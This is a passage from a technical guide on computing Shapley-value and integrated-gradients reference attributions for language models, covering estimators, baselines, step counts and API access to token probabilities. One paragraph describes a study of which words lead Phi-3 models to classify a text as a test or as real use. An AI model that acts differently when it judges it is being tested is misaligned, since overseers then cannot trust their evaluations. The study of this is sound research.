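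Sampling can be accurate enough to serve as a standard if the evaluator is willing to draw enough samples. Ancona and colleagues used sampling this way on three tasks to test DASP, their fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

| Task | Features | Inputs explained | How they obtained the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | Exact calculation, 262,144 network evaluations per input |
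| Classifying DNA sequences | 200 | 50 | About 800,000 rounds of sampling per input |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 784 | 50 | Sampling to convergence, about 6 million evaluations taking 4 hours |

For each feature and each coalition size, DASP calculates the mean and variance that a random coalition would produce in the network's first layer, instead of drawing individual coalitions. It then passes these through the remaining layers to get an average output with and without the feature. This takes on the order of n² network evaluations for n features, or fewer if it skips some coalition sizes.

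The DASP paper compared each method's scores with the standard using root mean squared error, which measures the size of the differences, and Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings. DASP came closer to the Shapley values than integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network. On the DNA task, DASP and the sampling methods did best, followed by a combination of DeepLIFT rules chosen for that task, which did better than integrated gradients. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP eventually became more accurate than DASP, but needed many more evaluations.

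Integrated gradients is further from the Shapley values than DASP is, but that doesn't make it a worse explanation of the network, because, unlike DASP, it wasn't designed to reproduce those values for a model with interactions.

Such tests need a standard with much less error than the methods being tested. If the standard's errors are independent of the method's, the standard's variance adds to the method's measured squared error. An explanation that gave the exact Shapley values for the running model would appear to be off by 0.25 on both x1 and x2 if it were compared with a standard estimated from four sampled orders.

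### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators get more accuracy from each payoff by learning how the features interact. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) trains a model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict payoffs from coalitions. The trees' exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The method, RegressionMSR, then uses the sampled payoffs to estimate a correction for the trees' prediction errors, so its random error depends on how well the trees fit. Without the correction, the estimate could remain wrong however many payoffs the evaluator sampled.

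*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. It also shows that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives the same scores as a version with all two-feature interactions added, which explains some of KernelSHAP's success. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, leaves out the terms that pairing cancels and uses decision trees to choose which of the remaining interactions to include.

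Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight models for which they could compute the exact values, using about 100 payoffs per feature. The results below, for four of those models, are permutation sampling's mean squared error divided by each method's. LeverageSHAP is a 2025 refinement of KernelSHAP.

| | Text, 14 tokens | Image, 16 patches | Health survey, 79 features | Crime data, 101 features |
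|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| RegressionMSR | 20 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 9 | 60 | 21 |

These are large savings, because permutation sampling needs 60 times as many orders to reduce its squared error 60-fold. But the text and image models were small enough for exact calculation, and an evaluator with 14 features would do better to compute all 16,384 payoffs than to sample.

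The benchmark also included a method that assumes no interaction involves five or more features. It was among the most accurate on several tree-based models but did worse than permutation sampling on the text and image networks, where larger interactions mattered. An estimator's accuracy on tabular data is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on a language model.

### Language models with random output

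Everything so far assumes that each coalition has a fixed payoff. A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same shortened prompt can produce different answers and payoffs. An evaluator can avoid this by using the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer. If the payoff has to come from generated text, the randomness affects the Shapley calculation itself, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP*.

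Completeness depends on the intermediate payoffs cancelling, because each one is added to the credit of the feature that has just joined and subtracted from the credit of the next. Suppose the features of the model in the running example join in the order x1, x2, x3, and the evaluator queries the model again each time a payoff is needed. If the payoff for {x1, x2} is 1.0 when x2 joins but 0.9 when x3 joins, the credits are 0, 1.0 and 0.5. They add up to 1.5, although the output changed by only 1.4.

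Storing the first payoff for each coalition and reusing it restores completeness and reduces the number of calls for an exact calculation from about n·2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. However, the scores are then exact for a game made of one random draw per coalition, and a second run with an empty cache would produce a different game. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per coalition and storing the average reduces the noise and keeps the scores complete.

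With many features, the same coalition rarely comes up twice, so caching payoffs saves little computation. Covert and Lee offer an alternative for payoffs that are averages over random outcomes. The Shapley values of the average payoff equal the average of the Shapley values over the outcomes, so the evaluator can draw a new outcome with each new coalition and needs precise averages only for the empty and full coalitions. In their tests, where each outcome was a randomly chosen data row, this was far faster than averaging every payoff first.

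Naudot and colleagues also study a shortcut that changes the game. A window slides along the prompt, and only the features inside it are ever removed. The method computes Shapley values within each window and averages them for features that fall in several. With 10 features and a window of 3, this takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024. Applied to the running model with a window of 2, it gives:

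| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of x1 and x2, x3 kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Window of x2 and x3, x1 kept | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.65 |

The scores no longer add up to 1.4, and x1 and x2 get different scores despite having the same role in the game. This example has no random error, so more calls would not help.

Naudot and colleagues tested these variants on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the payoff was the similarity between the model's answers to the shortened and full prompts. They compared each variant's scores with a full Shapley calculation that used fresh draws. The cached version agreed with the full calculation most consistently, followed by a window of three, then removing one symptom at a time.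 The full calculation was itself noisy, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Another way to avoid sampling is to replace the language model with something simpler when calculating Shapley values. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearest-neighbour search to find similar passages in the context, and defines the payoff by whether they vote for the token that the language model produced. An efficient algorithm then computes the Shapley values without sampling. These values can help a reader find supporting evidence, but as a fidelity standard they describe the nearest-neighbour vote, which may not depend on the same words as the language model does.

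### When to stop and what to report

Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule that adapts to the size of the scores. Sampling continues until the largest standard error is less than a chosen fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an early estimate of the spread also gives a forecast of the samples required:

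N ≈ [ σ / (t · gap) ]²

where σ is the largest standard deviation of a single sample. In the running model, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, so t = 0.01 requires 250,000 unpaired orders. For permutation sampling, the evaluator can calculate σ from the credits in each order, treating each pair as one sample if the orders are paired. For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee suggest several independent small runs, whose variance the evaluator then scales down to the full sample size.

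The rule can stop sampling too early if it is applied after only a few orders. In the running model, four unpaired orders all give x1 the same credit one time in eight. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the rule stops at scores of 0 and 1 for two features that should both have 0.5. Fixing a minimum sample size in advance guards against this.

If a comparison uses only the top features, the evaluator should also check how many standard errors separate the last feature included from the first one left out. In the running model, the Shapley values of x1 and x2 are each 0.1 above that of x3, a gap of two standard errors after 100 unpaired orders and three after 225. The evaluator should compute the standard error from the difference between the two features' scores in each order, because scores from the same order depend on one another. The true values of x1 and x2 are equal, so sampling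 more orders cannot show which ranks first, and an explanation should not lose marks for putting either one first.

A direct check is to compute the reference twice with different random draws and compare the two runs using the same measure that will be used to score the explanation. With four unpaired orders, two runs on the example model give the same top two only about a third of the time. If two runs of the reference agree that rarely, a low score for an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

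A published comparison should give the estimator, whether it used pairing or a penalty, the number of payoffs and model calls per input, and either the standard error of each score or the agreement between repeated runs. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) offers ways to estimate the standard error by resampling when the evaluator never draws the same coalition twice. The comparison should also give the number of background rows, because a standard error calculated with one fixed set of rows doesn't include the variation from using a different set. For generated text, it should add the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, the number of answers per coalition, and whether the evaluator cached them. When the scores don't add up to the required total, some software divides the missing amount equally among the features, so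 the comparison should give the size of the gap before that correction.

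## Computing an integrated-gradients reference: baseline input, path and number of steps

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from the baseline input to the actual one. A plain gradient is taken only at the actual input, so it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one feature, x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives x no credit, although x alone produced the output. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients includes the gradients between 0 and 1 and gives x a score of 1.

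The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

where x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline input and t is the fraction of the way between them. In practice a sum replaces the integral:

1. Choose the baseline input, the output to explain and the number of steps, m.
2. Place m equally spaced points on the straight line from the baseline input to the actual input.
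3. At each point, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature.
4. Average each feature's gradients and multiply by the distance the feature has moved.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated gradients needs one backward pass per step, however many features there are, because each pass gives the gradients for all features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps. Shapley sampling takes about 10,000 model calls for a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image. But integrated gradients requires white-box access and an output that changes smoothly. A yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the threshold, so all the computed scores would be zero even if the decision changed along the path. The evaluator has to use the probability or the log-odds instead.

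In the running model, all three features equal t on the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1):

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient on the path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2² | t² | 1/3 |
| x2 | 2·x1·x2 | 2t² | 2/3 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores add up to 1.4, as completeness requires. The top two features are x2 and x3, not x1 and x2 as under Shapley values.

### Why the two references disagree

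Integrated gradients is a version of the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and which economists use to divide the cost of a project. We can connect it to the ordinary Shapley value by cutting each feature's move from 0 to 1 into N equal slices and treating every slice as a separate player. With one slice per feature, x1 gets its ordinary Shapley value of 0.5. With two slices its total is 0.417, and with ten it is 0.35. In general the total is 1/3 + 1/(6N), which approaches the integrated-gradients score of 1/3 as N grows. This happens because a random order of many slices nearly always mixes them so evenly that the features rise together, along the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses.

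*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a rule for products of powers of the features, with each feature measured from its baseline value. Integrated gradients divides the product among the features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that appear in it. The exponents in x1·x2² are 1 and 2, so integrated gradients gives the scores of 1/3 and 2/3. The two methods agree when every exponent is 1, and therefore for any model that is linear in each feature separately, even if it multiplies features together. They also agree when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, because there is no joint effect to divide. They can differ when the output curves or bends in a feature that also interacts with another, as x1·x2² does in x2.

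Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the proportional rule, arguing that an equal split looks naive for x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101. But an exponent can depend on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose a model computes x1·x2², where x2 is the side of a square tile. Integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 1/3 and x2 a share of 2/3. If the data recorded the tile's area, z, instead, the same model would be x1·z, and each feature would get 1/2, although the output for every tile would be the same. The Shapley values would not change. Using integrated gradients as a reference therefore assumes that the scale on which a feature varies is meaningful, which is doubtful for a column that an analyst could as easily have squared or put on a log scale.

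Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) give another example where the two methods disagree, the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1,3) with a baseline of (0,0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and x2 gets nothing. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because removing either feature brings the output to 0. They call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". The explanation "x1 was the limiting factor" fits integrated gradients, while "both were necessary" fits the Shapley value.

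### The axioms and the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effect of unnatural test inputs. They started with two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their layers are arranged differently. Plain gradients violate sensitivity, and DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies both, along with completeness, linearity (which corresponds to Shapley's additivity) and the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

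These axioms don't single out the straight line, because adding up gradients along any other smooth path between the same two points satisfies them too. In the running model, the choice of path decides how x1 and x2 share the product:

| Path from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| x1 moves first, then x2, then x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x2 moves first, then x1, then x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
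| Average over all six orders (the Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 2017 paper argued for the straight line by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features the same score whenever swapping them never changes the output and they have the same baseline value and the same input value.

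Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount gaps in both claims. The theorem about path methods came from research on cost sharing, and it applies to machine-learning models only with the further condition that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline input to the actual input. Even then, the theorem allows averages over many paths, including the Shapley value. The claim about symmetry failed because the symmetry requirement doesn't constrain features whose values differ. In 2021 Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out that a path can meet the requirement by running straight when the values match and bending whenever they don't.

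Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding affine scale invariance, the rule that changing a feature's units must not change the scores. This rule requires the path to have the same shape for every input. Among such paths on which no feature's value reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved results that don't assume a single path. One relies on proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline input is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1,3), the output is 64, and integrated gradients divides it into 16 and 48. The Shapley values are 19 and 45, which break the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi had based an earlier uniqueness proof on proportionality, but they borrowed too directly from cost sharing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede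 that the axiom makes more sense for investors who pay into one fund than for the inputs of a model. Another of their results replaces it with a rule about responsiveness. Suppose that, everywhere between the baseline and the actual input, one output responds to a feature at least as strongly as another output responds to some other feature. The first feature must then get at least as much credit per unit of change as the second.

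The uniqueness of integrated gradients is now well established, but it depends on accepting one of these extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

### How many steps are enough

Sampled Shapley values vary from run to run. Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time, so repeating the calculation is no check on its accuracy. Its numerical error comes from replacing the integral with a sum. The 2017 formula reads the gradient at the end of each step, which overstates the scores of x1 and x2 because their gradients grow along the path:

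| Steps | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | Gap from 1.4 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.880 | 0.4 | 1.720 | 0.320 | x1, x2 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.770 | 0.4 | 1.555 | 0.155 | x2, x3 |
| 50 | 0.343 | 0.687 | 0.4 | 1.430 | 0.030 | x2, x3 |
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 1.400 | 0 | x2, x3 |

With five steps, the integrated-gradients estimate gives the wrong top two features, which happen to be the top two under Shapley values. An evaluator who stopped at five steps might wrongly conclude that the two references agree.

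The total is a useful check here, unlike in permutation sampling, because a sum of gradients matches it only if the steps are fine enough or the errors cancel. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the total is about right. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output was highly nonlinear. The running model needs 22 steps to come within 5%.

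Evaluating each gradient at the midpoint of its step reduces the error and takes less computation than adding steps. With five steps, the attributions are then 0.33, 0.66 and 0.4, which add up to 1.39. This is closer to the correct total than the result of using 100 steps with gradients evaluated at the end of each step, which is off by 0.015.

Scores can add up to the correct total even when each is wrong, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. For the function x1² − x2² at (1,1), with a baseline input of (0,0), the exact scores are 1 and −1. Using five steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, gives 1.2 and −1.2. Both scores are off by 20%, but they still add up to the correct total of exactly 0. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether any score or rank that matters for the comparison changes.

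### Choosing the baseline input

No number of steps can correct for an unsuitable baseline input. The formula multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature whose actual value equals its baseline value always scores zero. In the running model, three reasonable-looking choices produce all three possible pairs of top features:

| Baseline input | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
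| (0,0,0) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 1.4 | x2, x3 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | x1, x3 |
| Average over the eight combinations of 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.2 | 0.95 | x1, x2 |

With the baseline input (0,1,0), x2 scores zero although setting it to 0 would remove the whole product. The scores still pass the completeness check, because they add up to 1.4. The baseline input also follows the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to pick one with an output near zero, since f(0,1,0) is 0. They add that the baseline input should carry no signal of its own. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were the baseline input for an elephant picture, the scores would partly reflect the microscope. Shapley values with a fixed baseline of (0,1,0) also give x2 a score of zero. Averaging over several baseline inputs fixes this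 here, and also brings the top two into line with the Shapley values.

The usual baseline for images is black, which gives dark objects little credit, as it does with Shapley values. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues observed in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) that an all-black image is also an outlier for most trained networks. They compared black with random noise on 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers. To test each attribution map, they replaced its highest-scoring patches with random pixels and measured the area under the curve of the falling output; a smaller area is better. Noise reduced the area from 23.6 to 21.5 for one network and from 22.9 to 21.1 for the other. Averaging over five noise images instead of one made almost no difference. However, the test may have favoured noise because it also used noise to remove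 the patches. Goh and colleagues also say that a random-noise image is no less of an outlier for the network than a black one.

By 2024 researchers had also tried white images, blurred copies of the input, and examples drawn from the training data. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) reported no consensus on which was best. Zhuo and Ge's method changes the path as well. They argue that a straight line often crosses regions where the output barely changes but the gradients still point in other directions, so irrelevant background pixels accumulate scores. Their path starts at the actual input and moves step by step towards an input that the network represents like an example of another class. For a photograph of a Doberman, this highlights the dog's body, whereas using a black baseline input misses the dark fur and highlights the white background.

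Such a path may produce better maps, but it is a less neutral standard. Zhuo and Ge build it from activations in a hidden layer, so two networks with identical outputs can get different scores. The theorems that favour integrated gradients concern the straight line, so they don't apply to this path. For a reference, it is simpler to keep the straight line and repeat the calculation with several defensible baseline inputs. If an explanation scores well with one baseline and badly with another, the comparison depends on the choice of baseline, which the explanation may not have been meant to address.

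### Kinks and flat stretches

Many networks contain functions with kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. One is ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients are still defined if the path crosses a kink, because a single point adds nothing to an integral, but they can be undefined if the path runs along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2) at (1,1) with a baseline input of (0,0). The two features are equal at every point on the path, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere along it, and neither do the integrated gradients.

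Software still returns numbers because it uses a conventional slope at a kink, often 0 for ReLU. With that slope, x2 gets the full credit of 1 if the maximum is written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and x1 gets it if the maximum is written as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1, so implementation invariance fails in practice. Small changes to the input also matter, since all the credit goes to x1 at (1, 0.99) and to x2 at (0.99, 1). The Shapley values stay close to 1/2 each in all these cases. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives 1/2 each at (1, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that for paths that only cross kinks, the smoothed network's scores approach those of the original as the smoothing shrinks. An evaluator can therefore smooth the network slightly and check whether the scores jump.

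In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that flat stretches can also make integrated gradients miss features that matter. Their example is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at the input (0,0) with a baseline input of (−1,−1). The output is 0 along the whole path, so both features score zero, yet raising x1 to 2.1 would lift the output to 0.1. They extend the argument to smooth functions, where the gradients along the path may be tiny without being zero.

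Whether this is a failure depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The output is 0 at both ends of the path, so the features have no difference to account for, and zero scores satisfy completeness. The Shapley values with the same baseline input are zero too. Neither reference can be used to judge a claim such as "a higher x1 would have changed the answer", which concerns inputs beyond the actual one. The same applies when gradients are tiny all along the path, because the output then changes very little between its ends. A flat stretch does cause a numerical error if the output jumps between two sampled points and is flat at all of them. The scores are then near zero even though the output has changed, and the completeness check detects the mismatch.

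### From numbers to words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Integrated gradients scores each number as a separate feature. The evaluator then adds each token's scores into a single score, which preserves completeness.

The usual baseline input for text replaces each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance, though they acknowledged that it isn't a valid input. They used this baseline to explain a network that classified questions by the type of answer required. They found that "how many" pushed the network towards a numeric answer, as one would hope, but the name "Charles" pushed it towards a yes-or-no answer.

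The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem when the input is text. An income halfway between 0 and 40,000 is one that somebody could have, but the vector halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "morning" doesn't correspond to any word, and the model never received such a vector during training. The model still produces an output and a gradient there, and that gradient counts as much in the average as the gradient at the real sentence. Sanyal and Ren proposed a variant in 2021 whose path stays closer to the embeddings of actual words.

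*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies the standard recipe to two of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models to find out which words make a model classify a text as a test rather than real use. The baseline input is all zeros, the path has 50 steps, and the output is the difference between the model's raw scores for the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment". The researchers discarded the gradients for the instructions around the text, so that only the text received scores. But these scores no longer add up to the change in output, because the baseline input had blanked out the instructions too. It is cleaner to keep fixed instructions in the baseline input. They then automatically score zero, and the scores of the other tokens add up to the effect of the text alone. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence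 in the baseline input for their translation network.

### Evidence from language models

Recent tests have given conflicting results on how well integrated gradients works on language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour, compared it with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients was the most reliable of the three for both language models and models that also process images.

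Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They examined a sentence for which LLaMA-3.2, an open model from Meta, predicted the word "liberal". A plain gradient at the actual input singled out the earlier word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave most of the credit to tokens near the start of the sentence. To find out why, they plotted the gradients along the path. Near the zero baseline input, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first few positions whatever these contain. Further along, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The gradients resembled those at the actual input only near the end of the path.

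Completeness cannot correct this distortion, because the scores must include any large change in output that occurs while the input is still almost blank. The scores accurately describe the path from a blank input to the sentence, but much of that path passes through inputs from which we learn little about how the model processes text.

Liu and colleagues also ran removal tests on six models, with 1,000 passages for each of two tasks. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word. The table compares integrated gradients with input × gradient, which uses only the gradient at the actual input, on four of the twelve combinations of model and task. A larger number means the tokens ranked highest by that method had more influence on the model's prediction.

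| Model and task | Integrated gradients, zeros replace tokens | Input × gradient, zeros replace tokens | Integrated gradients, padding replaces tokens | Input × gradient, padding replaces tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word of a passage | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a passage | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word of a passage | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
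| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients did clearly worse on the LLaMA model with either replacement. On the Gemma models, it did much worse in one case and better in the other, but both differences disappeared when padding tokens replaced the removed words, so those results depend as much on the test as on the method. The gradient methods that Liu and colleagues propose did significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations when zeros replaced the tokens.

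The version of integrated gradients in these tests also differs from the one an evaluator would use as a reference. It takes 20 steps, which is few for a path whose gradients change so sharply near its start. It also scores each token by the length of its vector of scores instead of their sum. If two parts of an embedding contribute 3 and −3, their sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2. Lengths have no sign and do not add up to the change in output. The tests therefore give good reason to doubt the zero baseline on language models, but they don't measure how a reference would perform with more steps and signed scores that add up to the change in output.

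Pramanik and colleagues tested integrated gradients on four language models, using 2,000 paragraphs that each join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Two other language models marked the relevant words in the science passage. The metric subtracts the credit on the story from the credit on the marked words. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, so the irrelevant story received more credit. This fits the finding about early tokens, since the story comes first. But the size of the scores is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues say they scaled each paragraph's credit to add up to 1. A method that assigns no negative credit should then score between −1 and 1, yet their own method, which assigns none, scored from 4.25 to 5.10. The metric also assumes that the models relied on the marked words.

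Masked diffusion language models offer a better baseline input because they learn to restore text in which a [MASK] token has replaced anywhere from none to all of the words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the embedding of that token as the baseline input for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model from Guide Labs. For this model, [MASK] means "no information at this position". The researchers argue that models that generate one token at a time have no such trained baseline, because zeros and padding tokens never had that meaning in training.

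This solves the problem at the start of the path but not between the baseline and the input. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along the path, but its training examples contained whole words and whole masks, never a vector 30% of the way from one to the other. A Shapley reference that replaces words with [MASK] evaluates the model only on mixtures of intact and masked words, which its training covered.

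## What access to the model each method needs

Shapley sampling needs only black-box access, which means that the evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Integrated gradients needs white-box access to the weights and the internal computation. Each method also has more specific requirements:

| | Shapley sampling | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Freedom to send altered inputs | Entry at the embedding layer, for text |
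| Output | Any number, including a decision scored 1 or 0 | A number that changes smoothly with the input |
| Computation | Often thousands of model calls | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes, with enough memory for each |
| Stability | A model version that stays fixed during the run | A saved copy of the weights |
| Steps between input and output | Can include searches, tools and sampled words | Must all have usable gradients |

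Integrated gradients needs this memory because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every layer, most of which a model in ordinary use can discard as it goes. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. The intermediate results need additional memory, which grows with the length of the text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) left out integrated gradients for models of that size and above for lack of memory.

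### Hosted models and token probabilities

Companies offer many of their strongest models only as hosted services, which customers can query without receiving the weights. This rules out integrated gradients for almost everyone except the developer. Shapley sampling is still possible, and its most convenient payoff is the probability of the model's original answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36. Evaluators can easily read the token probabilities when they run the model on their own machine, but hosted services often withhold them.

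OpenAI's current models return token probabilities only in some settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless they turn the model's reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A model may also rely on different input words when it answers at once than when it reasons first, so a reference computed with reasoning off may not fit an explanation of an answer given with reasoning on.

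Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers query Claude with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) told developers at the time that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Some newer models no longer return these probabilities. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, got no probabilities from either model, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned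 them. A reply in that thread described this as intended for all 3.X models.

Support for log probabilities can vary within a model family, so evaluators should test the exact model they plan to use. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini, even with reasoning off.

A service that returns probabilities may not return the one the evaluator needs, which is the probability of the original answer given a shortened prompt. Chat services usually give probabilities only for the tokens the model has just written and a few alternatives. That is often enough for a one-word answer, because the original answer may be among the alternatives even if the model now gives a different one. With a longer answer, the model may start differently when the prompt is shortened, and the later probabilities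 are then for a different text.

Some methods need probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues remove a prompt token by averaging over every token that could replace it, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one given the rest of the prompt. This is a form of conditional draw that uses the model's own distribution, and probabilities for only 20 tokens are not enough for it.

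### Payoffs when the service returns only text

If the answer is one of a few labels, the evaluator can query the model repeatedly and count how often the original label comes back. Seventy matches in 100 tries give a payoff of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.046. Covert and Lee's method is usually more efficient than making 100 calls per coalition. It draws a new coalition for each random outcome, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it does not. Counts are better for estimating probability than log-odds, because the estimated log-odds are infinite when the label appears every time or never.

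Some services don't let the evaluator reduce the randomness of the model's output. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any sampling temperature below 1. It also ignores the seed, a number that would otherwise help make random output repeatable, and returns only one answer per request.

For free text, the payoff can be a sentiment score of the output instead of a similarity score, as Naudot and colleagues suggest. This suits explanations of why a reply was friendly or hostile, but two replies that state opposite facts in the same tone would get the same payoff. Asking the model to rate its own confidence gives a number directly, but the rating is a separate piece of generated text. A reference built on it explains the rating, and the words that raised it may not be the ones that produced the answer.

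The model must also stay the same from the first call to the last. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest". In September 2026 it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a change like this happens during a Shapley run, the scores mix payoffs from two systems and don't describe either one. Evaluators can choose a fixed version where one exists, and send the same test prompts at the start and end of the run to check for changes.

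### Whether the weights match the system in use

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute either Shapley values or integrated gradients, but the scores apply only to the downloaded model. The product that people use may differ from it in ways that change which features matter.

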